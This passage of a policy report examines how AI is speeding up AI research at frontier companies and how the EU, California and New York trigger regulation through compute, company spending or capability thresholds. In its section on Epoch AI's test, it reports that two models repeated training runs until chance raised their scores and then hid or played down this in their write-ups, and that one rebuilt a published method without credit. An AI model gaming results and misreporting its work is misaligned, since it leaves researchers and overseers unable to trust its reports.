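where *a* is how much a small improvement in AI could raise later research productivity, χ is the fraction of that gain that survives testing, review and integration into the next model, and σ is how much harder the improvement makes further progress. Above 1, the effects of an improvement grow from one development cycle to the next. Below 1, they fade.

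For example, suppose a 1 per cent improvement in AI could raise research productivity by 2 per cent, half of this gain is realised, and the improvement makes further progress 0.8 per cent harder. R is then 0.5 × 2 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25. If the company's reviewers fall behind and only 30 per cent of the gain is realised, R drops to 0.75, although the model is the same. Under the simpler assumptions behind the table, all of the gain is realised, productivity rises in proportion to software quality, and R equals *r*.

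The formula does not include the company's basic pace of research, which depends on things like money and staff. A company can therefore make very fast progress by spending more while R stays below 1, or have an R slightly above 1 and look ordinary for years. The length of a development cycle also matters, because in Burtsev's model a small lead can grow by at most a factor of R each cycle. With an R of 1.2 and six months between generations, the lead can grow by at most 20 per cent every six months, however many researchers the company has. R can also fall back below 1 as easy ideas run out, until a new approach opens up more of them.

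Burtsev uses illustrative numbers and does not estimate R for any real company. Estimating R would require knowing how much a better model speeds up later research, but existing tests mostly measure whether a model can do research tasks.

### What Anthropic measured

The most detailed figures on AI's part in AI research come from Anthropic, which has data that outsiders lack and a commercial interest in impressive results. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code Anthropic added to its codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer added eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. Anthropic called the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because counting lines measures quantity rather than quality.

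The company also asked 130 research employees in March 2026 how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would have without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, had found that an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff gave little evidence about risk, partly because people are poor at judging how much AI speeds them up.

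Fixed tests avoid that problem. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled human would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The result depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, so it doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its real models 52 times as fast. It does show a large improvement at a task whose goal somebody has already chosen.

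Anthropic then asked a team of Claude agents to work on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing power. The agents designed all the experiments, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

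Choosing the right direction is harder to measure. Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model or the human had the better idea. The best model from November 2025 had the better idea 51 per cent of the time, and Mythos Preview did 64 per cent of the time. At 127 other moments, when the human had chosen well, the models did better about 20 per cent of the time. If these two groups are representative, a model with rates of 64 and 20 per cent would beat the human more than half the time only if more than about two-thirds of all decisions were wrong turns. Models have improved, but on this evidence a company would get worse decisions by leaving all of them to the model.

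### METR's estimate of the overall effect

All of these figures concern parts of the work. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR tried to establish whether the company's models improve faster as a result, which is what matters for self-amplification. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and AI use.

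METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence was the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Since October 2025, this score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less closely tuned to the tests than its competitors' models. Many of the tests were also becoming too easy to be useful for comparing the best models.

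METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors had contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that models from July had crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

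Readers cannot check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could accelerate other developers. The redactions covered estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR took no payment for the work, and it disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. It also acknowledged that criticising redactions could lead companies to deny it access in the future.

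Outsiders would have had trouble seeing the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looks only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump at Mythos Preview and no other change in pace. The acceleration is much clearer when the company's unreleased models are included. It also surprised specialists such as Ryan Greenblatt, who had modelled the question and expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 during the year.

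A doubling in the pace of AI progress does not prove that there is a self-amplifying loop. If a company gave all its researchers a very good tool, its pace might double once and then stay the same. New methods can have a similar effect. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of AI capability and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering. Money can also speed up progress. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) describes how better models bring in revenue that pays for more compute. By Todd's figures, the revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. That feedback could accelerate progress even if AI did none of the research.

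### Whether AI can do a research project alone

Epoch AI tested what models could do without researchers directing them. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe asking GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a post-training method that would beat Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a strong method that humans had recently invented. In that method, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Fable 5 had seen the paper that introduced it. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access.

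On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of the human method's improvement. But it made training much slower, and when Epoch AI compared the methods after similar amounts of time, the figure fell to 15 per cent. The method seems to have come from earlier work that Sol had access to. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models inflated their reported results by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a higher score, and their transcripts show that they knew the repeats would have this effect. Fable 5 described the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's omitted them.

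The models had trouble carrying out a good idea as well as finding one. Newer models had probably seen the paper during training, but none matched the original result. GPT-6 Astra did best, by rebuilding part of the published method without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild the method but stopped after several failed experiments.

This was a hard standard, because Epoch AI chose the paper knowing it had succeeded. Most human researchers with the same budget would probably not have matched it. It was also only one task, and Owen and Bye note that recent models score far better than those of a year earlier. Still, the result is evidence against any claim that AI can already run AI research by itself.

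It is compatible with METR's estimate, because AI that cannot finish a project alone may still save researchers most of their time on it if they choose the direction and catch inflated results. METR had criticised Anthropic in May 2026 for overlooking the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before AI fully automated it.

### The case that bottlenecks will hold progress back

Sceptics have good reason to question first what the eightfold rise in code shows. An engineer with an AI assistant may write long programs where short ones would do, or build tools that nobody needed enough to build before. Anthropic's staff use Claude for work they would not otherwise have done, including some long-postponed repairs, so more code can mean more low-priority work.

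Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own opinion, thinks the figure is still some evidence about research speed. Suppose that engineers used to spend half their time on code and half on other work, and that every piece of code needs a fixed amount of that other work. Even instant coding could then only double their code output. If they produce eight times as much, either the other work has become faster too or they do less of it for each line. Faster other work would be a large productivity gain, but doing less of it might mean they are taking less care. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his analysis.

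Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that also applies to research, the parts of a process that nobody has sped up limit the speed of the whole. If AI makes 80 per cent of the work on a research project ten times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the project goes about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did that 80 per cent instantly, the project would go only five times as fast. Anthropic has already run into this limit, because its employees could not review code as fast as Claude wrote it.

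Companies can respond by automating the bottleneck. Anthropic now has Claude check every proposed change, but calculated that this would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted details of the bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot judge how thoroughly METR could rule them out.

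Computing power is probably the hardest bottleneck to remove. However quickly researchers come up with ideas, they need chips and time to test them. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses an equation from Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where compute is the amount the company uses for research. With ten times the labour and the same compute, progress would be only about 3.5 times as fast.

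This bottleneck could stop a loop from amplifying itself. If the research effort in the earlier example grows as software quality to the power of 0.55, each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 0.55) times as long as the last. For *r* = 1.2 the factor is about 1.2, so progress slows down. It would speed up only if *r* were above about 1.8. But better algorithms also let experiments run on less compute, which would weaken the bottleneck without anyone buying more chips. Genewein and colleagues compare these efficiency gains to having a larger fleet of chips.

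METR attributes 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, but Tadepalli puts AI's share below half after accounting for increased spending on compute for experiments. A company whose researchers work faster has a strong reason to buy more of this compute. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute, which is a different quantity. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a cause, since in Tadepalli's account the company buys the extra compute because AI has made its researchers more productive. If Tadepalli is right, a regulator that restricted research compute would slow the company more than METR's attribution suggests.

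Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, infers from the bottlenecks how much AI must already be contributing. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Overall progress comes from both training compute and better algorithms. If each used to contribute half, and only the algorithms have sped up, they must be improving three times as fast for overall progress to double. Allowing for uncertainty, she uses a range of two to three times. Researchers also need compute for experiments, so if labour and compute matter about equally, labour must have increased by the square of that, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she puts the increase in labour at about ten times.

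Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelve times, close to Cotra's estimate. But her estimate, which she calls very uncertain, depends on METR's factor of two for the acceleration and on AI being responsible for most of it. If the true acceleration were 1.4, or if extra research compute explained half of it, the implied gain would be much smaller. Her point about easy ideas is more robust. As they run out, even maintaining a doubled pace requires more and more help from AI, unless the company adds other resources faster.

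Research judgement may be a different kind of limit, because a company cannot simply buy more of it. Choosing a bad direction wastes the work that follows, even if each experiment is cheap. Anthropic replies that major new ideas are years apart and that most progress between them is incremental, with researchers making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Claude is good at this kind of work, so even if it never develops good judgement, each researcher can direct far more work than before.

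This reply explains why research can get faster with people in charge, but it does less to show that AI could take over from them. Incremental research also requires deciding which results to trust, and the models in Epoch AI's experiment got this wrong. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that those newer models also failed to meet Epoch AI's standard for employees on its own work tasks. Anthropic expects judgement to improve as other skills have, and the rise from 51 to 64 per cent is slight evidence that it may.

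### What a regulator would have to observe

Burtsev's R depends on the model, but also on how fast people review its work, how many experiments they can run and how hard the next advance is. A company with vast computing power and a largely automated process might use a model in a self-amplifying loop, while a university using the same model might not. A test of the model alone would give the same score in both places.

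The evidence also takes time to accumulate. A regulator would need records from several generations of models, showing how much each one sped up research, how much of its work went into the next model, how long each cycle took and how much more effort each further gain required. The speedup is the hardest to establish, because it requires estimating how fast the company's research would have gone without the model. Many of the relevant models do this work in internal deployment, and the records are of the kind that Anthropic removed from METR's report. A regulator with legal powers could demand them, but would still have to interpret evidence that left METR and Anthropic's own researchers significantly uncertain.

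Simpler proxies would misclassify companies in predictable ways. A limit on the rate of progress would apply to a company that had only bought more chips or found a good new training method, but would miss a loop that had just begun to amplify itself. A limit on the share of research that AI does would apply to a fully automated company even if its progress was slowing, but would miss a company whose progress was accelerating while people still made the decisions.

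Even with complete records from one company, a regulator might not be able to tell whether progress is self-amplifying, because improvements spread between companies through published papers, shared software and employees who change jobs. Suppose that each unit of progress at either of two companies leads to 0.7 units of further progress at the same company and 0.4 at the other. A regulator who examined each company separately would find that a unit of progress led to less than one further unit there, and would conclude that neither company was self-amplifying. But each unit leads to 1.1 further units across the two companies, so their combined progress is self-amplifying.

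## Triggers based on training compute

Measuring how much AI speeds up its own improvement is hard even with a company's full records, so the first frontier AI laws start from training compute, which is much easier to count. Compute is usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as multiplying two decimal numbers. The European Union's main threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, while California and New York use 10²⁶.

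### Why lawmakers chose compute

Developers know roughly how much compute a large training run will use before it begins, because they have to plan the run and set aside chips for it. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how the Commission applies the EU's AI Act, developers should estimate this figure before the main pretraining run and notify the Commission within two weeks if the estimate exceeds 10²⁵ floating-point operations. No capability test could give notice this early, because the model has not yet been trained.

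The Commission also thought it infeasible to list precisely which abilities make a model general-purpose. Compute combines model size and the amount of training data into one number, which developers can estimate fairly easily.

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) adds that large training runs need scarce chips and a lot of energy, so regulators can trace those resources to the companies that use them. As long as more pretraining reliably produced better models, the size of a run also roughly indicated what the model would be able to do. The rules could therefore focus on a few rich companies and leave everyone else alone.

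California's statute has similar aims. It requires a state department to review the law's definitions every year and consider whether developers can tell early that the law covers them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result.

### How to count the operations

For a standard language model, a good approximation is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is training compute, P is the number of parameters (the weights that training adjusts) and D is the number of training tokens. The six comes from the work done on each token. Running the network takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and calculating how to adjust the weights takes about four more.

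A model with 70 billion parameters might be trained on 15 trillion tokens, which is roughly how much text Caputo says leading models used in early 2025. Its pretraining compute would be 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 63 per cent of the EU's threshold.

Someone can check this figure against the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their top speed and the fraction of that speed they achieved. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 989 trillion operations a second. At half that speed, 5,000 H100s would need about 30 days for this run. A developer that reported a tenth of the compute would have trouble accounting for the rest of the chips' running time.

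Now suppose the developer adds reinforcement learning. The model generates attempts at about two operations per parameter for each token, then trains on them at about six, so each token costs eight. The total grows as follows:

| Tokens of attempts | Reinforcement learning's share of the total | Total compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 trillion | 10% | 7.0 × 10²⁴ |
| 2.8 trillion | 20% | 7.9 × 10²⁴ |
| 6.6 trillion | 37% | 1.0 × 10²⁵ |
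| 11 trillion | 50% | 1.26 × 10²⁵ |

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) reported that industry observers put post-training at 10 to 20 per cent of total training compute, and that many expected the share to rise. At those levels the example model stays below the threshold, but with a larger share it crosses, even with the same number of parameters and pretraining data. The Commission therefore tells developers whose first estimate is below 10²⁵ to keep counting compute for as long as they work on the model.

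The formula gives only an approximate count. The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30 per cent, so a developer could honestly report 7.9 × 10²⁴ when the true figure was slightly above 10²⁵. The developer also has to decide which operations count. If it generates 100 samples of private training data and keeps ten, it must count the work of generating all 100. It can leave out safety tests, failed experiments with synthetic data, and the training of separate models that score the main model's answers. The Commission conceded that it could not write a complete list of what counts.

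Ball and Ramakrishnan raise other similar questions, such as whether repeated work should count twice when a run crashes and the developer restarts it from an earlier copy. These questions can be answered, but two American states could answer them differently, and companies near a threshold would have a reason to prefer the answer that kept them below it.

### Whom the laws cover

The EU's AI Act has two levels. The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. These criteria are only indicative, and a model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose however much compute its training used.

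The stricter duties apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this of any model whose cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer can try to rebut the presumption by showing that its model is not among the most advanced, but the duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the argument. The developer cannot avoid classification by citing its safeguards. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, if it judges that the model is as capable as the leading ones or has as large an impact.

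These duties fall on whoever places the model on the EU market, wherever that company is based. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model also counts as placed on the market if its developer uses it internally for processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. It is much less clear that a model used only for its developer's own research would count.

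If the original developer trains its model further, the new compute is added to the old total. Another company that modifies the model becomes responsible as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, that means more than 10²⁵ FLOP. If the company does not know the original figure, it uses a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other, as Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them and has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026.

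California's SB 53 covers fewer models. AGORA's archived copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations. That total includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained such a model or has started to, so the law can apply before training ends. Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers", those whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, was above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers have lighter duties.

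New York's RAISE Act will use the same two tests when it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities. Governor Hochul signed the amendments in March 2026. She had objected that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois followed in July with a law that DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes as very similar in scope. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a draft bill in Congress would override state laws for three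 years.

The example model with equal amounts of pretraining and reinforcement learning, at 1.26 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would therefore face the EU's stricter duties and none of the American ones. It would need about eight times as much compute to reach 10²⁶ FLOP.

### Gains that the count misses

A model can become more capable by working on each question for longer. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason before answering. Its smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and programming. That same month, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill that also used a threshold of 10²⁶. Ball and Ramakrishnan think o1-mini almost certainly fell below that threshold.

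The reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason counts towards the total, but the reasoning it does for users does not. Including that work would create a worse problem, because heavy use could push a model over the EU's threshold even if every task were easy. If customers of the 70-billion-parameter model had it generate 100 trillion tokens, the work would come to about 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is more than twice the pretraining figure and enough to cross the threshold.

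Distillation, training a small model on the outputs of a large one, creates a different gap. For example, training a parent model with 400 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens would take 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If that model then generated two trillion tokens of private training data for a model with eight billion parameters, generating the data would take about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and training the small model on it about 10²³. The small model's total would be 1.7 × 10²⁴, a sixth of the EU's threshold, because the Commission does not count the compute used to train the parent. If the developer had instead built the small model from some of the parent's weights, the parent's compute would count.

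New York's legislators tried to close this gap. The RAISE Act as first signed also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute cost more than $5 million, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The amended text has no such clause. A distilled model does not always match its parent, so the clause would have covered some harmless models, but without it the law could miss a small model that has kept the skill a regulator worries about.

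Better algorithms weaken a fixed threshold more gradually. Suppose a given capability requires 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute. If researchers find a method that needs half as much, a developer can reach the same capability with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, below the American threshold. After four such halvings, the developer would need only 10²⁵ FLOP. Legislators could lower the threshold each time, but it would then also cover less capable models trained with older, less efficient methods.

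The EU's rules do not count compute spent on exploratory research towards a model's training total if the research improves the model "only through lessons learnt by humans". That exemption suits a laboratory where people read the results and decide what to try next. If an AI system runs the experiments, draws the lessons and writes the new training method, the exemption arguably no longer applies, and the general rule of counting all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities would apply instead. The Commission may not have intended this, but it would have to decide how much of the compute from a year of automated research to count towards the resulting model.

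This matters most for a company that improves its models through many small training runs. For example, a company that does 500 runs of 2 × 10²³ FLOP each uses 10²⁶ FLOP in total. If each run continues training the weights from the last one, the model's total compute passes the EU's threshold shortly after the fiftieth run. If each run starts with new weights and inherits only better code and ideas, no model exceeds 2 × 10²³ FLOP under the usual way of counting. In that case, the company might be in the kind of self-amplifying loop that regulators most want to know about, yet none of its models would come near the threshold.

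### Whether the laws rest on an outdated picture of training

Caputo argued in 2025 that nearly every major frontier AI law, in force or in draft, assumed that capabilities came mainly from larger pretraining runs. He thought this assumption was failing. Several leading companies had reportedly been disappointed by their latest large runs, and some prominent researchers blamed a shortage of good training text. Meanwhile, reasoning models were improving by other means. If this continued, Caputo expected more companies to reach the frontier in more varied ways, so that regulators could no longer just track a few well-known companies.

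Caputo criticized the EU's Act more specifically, because he expected its 10²⁵ threshold to become the cutoff in practice. Under the Act, exceeding the threshold only creates a presumption, and the legal test is whether a model has the capabilities of the most advanced ones. But a regulator with limited staff cannot evaluate every general-purpose model against that test.

He has proved partly right, since post-training and computation during use have become more important, though pretraining still matters. The laws are also less tied to pretraining than the criticism suggests, since all three count reinforcement learning. Ball and Ramakrishnan make the stronger objection that reinforcement learning may produce more ability per operation than pretraining did. If so, the count would include the new training but understate its effect.

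Defenders reply that compute was meant only as a first filter. Most supporters of SB 1047 described its threshold as a rough proxy for the next generation of models, and the Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" in explaining its 10²³ test. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that the law often uses proxies and that nobody has found a better technical property of models to use as a trigger. They also expect the most powerful new models to exceed any compute threshold lawmakers set today, which limits how many dangerous models it would miss.

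A compute threshold works as a first filter only if a later stage can correct its errors. In the EU, the Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold and exempt one that falls above it. But designation depends on somebody noticing the model, and *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reports an internal note showing that the Commission put off further work on the systemic-risk criteria. California has no power to designate individual models. Its officials can recommend new definitions each year from January 2027, but the legislature would have to adopt them. The case for using compute as a first filter is therefore stronger for the EU's law than for California's, where a model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations is outside the definition.

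A fixed threshold also catches more models each year as compute becomes cheaper. The EU set its threshold with 2023 technology in mind, and by April 2026 observers expected tens of models to pass it within months, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. Experts and EU governments had called for an update, and the Commission had made reviewing the threshold a priority for the year but had not committed to changing it. Developers of unremarkable models can ask for an exemption, but reviewing each request takes officials' time away from the most capable models. Raising the threshold would save that time but miss more of the small, efficient models described above.

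### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose applying the law to large AI developers as organisations. Their sample wording would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on certain AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. The figure is illustrative. They would allow some rules about particular models within a regime that addresses the developer's activities as a whole.

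Their main argument is that some dangers do not come from any single model. A company might guard a valuable training method so poorly that a foreign government steals it. It might fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. Or it might own one model that can act skilfully on its own and another, much weaker model that knows secret facts about pathogens. In that case, the serious risk would arise only when somebody connected the two. A rule based on examining each model separately could miss all of these dangers.

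They compare AI developers to banks. American regulators approve medicines one by one, because a drug takes years to develop and does not usually become more dangerous once it is on sale. Financial products change quickly, and a failure in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky, so regulators supervise the bank itself. AI products also change quickly, but the list of companies that can spend a billion dollars a year developing them changes much more slowly. A law that applied to companies based on that spending would need less updating, and small companies would not have to wonder whether it covered them.

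The proposal covers the cases that a compute threshold misses, as long as they happen inside a large company. A developer above the $1 billion threshold remains covered whether it distils its models, finds a better algorithm, lets them reason for longer or replaces one large run with 500 small ones. It also can't avoid the law by failing to investigate a dangerous ability, whereas Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that a trigger based on dangerous properties would reward companies for not looking for them.

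A company-based trigger works less well outside those companies. If algorithms keep improving, a firm that spends $200 million may eventually build what once took $2 billion, and this trigger would miss it for the same reason a compute threshold would. California's legislature noted in SB 53 that models from smaller companies might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. A company-based rule also doesn't directly cover outsiders who build something more capable around a published model. Goemans and colleagues therefore treat supervision of companies as a complement to rules about models, along with oversight of the systems built on those models and the cloud services that run them.

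Spending is also harder to define than it looks. The sample wording covers research with the "express or foreseeable aim" of producing broad abilities comparable to a typical person's, so someone would have to decide which projects have that aim. A large technology company could argue that most of its budget went on advertising software or narrow research. Related companies could split the spending between them unless the law added their budgets together.

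New York and California have adopted part of the idea. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes how New York replaced its compute-based definition of a large developer with one based on revenue, bringing it closer to California's. Both states still require a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so neither has solved the problem of small models. Revenue is also a strange measure for a research company, because a new laboratory could spend $3 billion of its investors' money on a very powerful model and have nothing to sell. It would count as a frontier developer but would not have the additional duties of a large one. The $1 billion spending test would include it.

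A company-based trigger suits duties that apply all the time, such as keeping records. Regulators cannot use it to identify when a particular model has become dangerous, because the date a company's spending passes $1 billion is unrelated to what its models can do.

### What compute can reveal about a surprise

Crossing a compute threshold does not mark a change in ability. Ball and Ramakrishnan found no research showing that models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations are particularly likely to be able to cause a catastrophe. A model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations may be more dangerous than one trained with 1.1 × 10²⁶ if its developer had better data.

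Compute is most useful as a trigger before training, when it shows that a developer is planning a larger run than any it has done. Forecasts based on earlier models are less reliable for such runs, so this is a sensible time to arrange extra tests. A law could require them whenever a run would use, for example, three times as much compute as the developer's previous largest. The threshold would not need to be reset every year because it would depend on each developer's own largest run. The rule would still miss unexpected gains from a better training method or from a tool added after release.

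Compute figures can also help a regulator identify an unexpected capability gain after it happens, if the regulator also has test results. Suppose a company trains two models with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP each, and the second completes simulated cyberattacks three times as often as the first. With both sets of figures, the regulator can see that the company is getting more capability from the same amount of compute, and can ask what changed.

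The regulator would also need the company's own forecast to know whether the company was surprised. The EU already asks for something close to this, but only from developers who argue that a model above 10²⁵ FLOP should be exempt from the stricter duties. They are supposed to include the model's actual or forecast test scores. A developer that accepts those duties can notify the Commission with little more than a compute estimate and an explanation of how it was made. This procedure therefore doesn't require forecasts from the developers whose models are most likely to surprise the Commission.

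## Triggers based on measured capabilities

Lawmakers could instead tie a duty to what a model can do. A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which a developer or regulator must act. An if-then commitment specifies in advance what the developer will do, such as add safeguards or delay release, if tests show that a model has reached the threshold. Unlike a compute threshold, this would cover a small model with a dangerous skill and exempt a large harmless one. But measuring a skill is much harder than counting operations.

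AI companies wrote most of the existing thresholds themselves. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and describes the policy as voluntary. California's SB 53 gives such documents some legal force by requiring large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but each developer still chooses its own thresholds.

### How an if-then commitment works

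The procedure usually starts with identifying a threat. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a guide from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, describes the steps. Companies and outside experts first work out how someone might cause severe harm and which AI abilities would significantly help them do it. They then write down a level of capability that would be intolerable without safeguards, such as being able to help people with basic technical training make and use a biological weapon, and test new models for it.

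Testers may first compare the new model with an older one that the company has already judged safe. If the new model does consistently worse on biology questions, they can usually stop there. Otherwise, they look at what currently holds attackers back. If experts think novices fail because they lack laboratory skills, testers check whether the model can guide a novice through laboratory procedures. If it can, they may run a safe imitation of a larger part of the attack and compare novices who have the model with novices who do not.

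Trials that compare novices working with and without the model are slow and expensive, and they can still fail to show whether the model helps. Suppose 10 of 40 novices succeed with the model and 4 of 40 succeed without it. The success rate is 25 per cent with the model and 10 per cent without it, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from slightly below zero to about 31 percentage points. A cautious regulator could find this result alarming even though a company that wanted to release the model could call it inconclusive.

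Comparing a new model with older ones works worst for unexpected gains. An older model's safety record is weak evidence about a new model that outperforms it, so the test that takes the least work is of little use at the frontier. The Frontier Model Forum also warns that a model can gain a new kind of ability, such as operating a computer, while looking less capable on established tests. It recommends that experts then consider whether the new ability changes the risk, but they can do this only if someone has noticed the ability.

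### What the companies' self-improvement thresholds measure

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research, but they measure different things. Anthropic's threshold is "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", as quoted from its filing with the US securities regulator in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). In Cotra's summary of the July 2026 version, the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects overall progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and if the speed-up plausibly comes from AI doing research work rather than from extra compute or other inputs.

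OpenAI's levels in the table come from the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's from the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework.

| Threshold | What the company measures | Who decides | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Whether AI has doubled the pace of progress, or is expected to | Anthropic, with some outside review | Extra safety requirements under its own policy |
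| OpenAI, "high" | Whether the model helps each researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would | OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal safety group | Stronger security |
| OpenAI, "critical" | Whether AI outperforms human research scientists, or a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | The same | A halt to further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards |
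| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Whether using the model has substantially sped up AI progress | Google's internal review bodies | Stronger security, and a safety review before release or large-scale internal use |
| Google DeepMind, automation | Whether the model can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | The same | Stronger security still, and the same review |

The same facts could therefore lead to three different answers. If AI made a company's progress 1.9 times as fast, the company would be just short of Anthropic's threshold and far short of the fivefold speed-up in OpenAI's critical level. Under Google DeepMind's acceleration level, somebody would have to decide whether that is "substantial", and most people would probably say yes. The comparison is rough because the companies also measure from different starting points.

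Some of these thresholds describe a skill, and others describe a result. A company can test before release whether a model can do the work of a research engineer. A doubling in the pace of research is closer to what people fear, but the company can measure it only by using the model and waiting, by which time research has already sped up. To address this, Anthropic's policy also treats the threshold as met if the company expects a doubling.

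### How Anthropic applied its threshold in 2026

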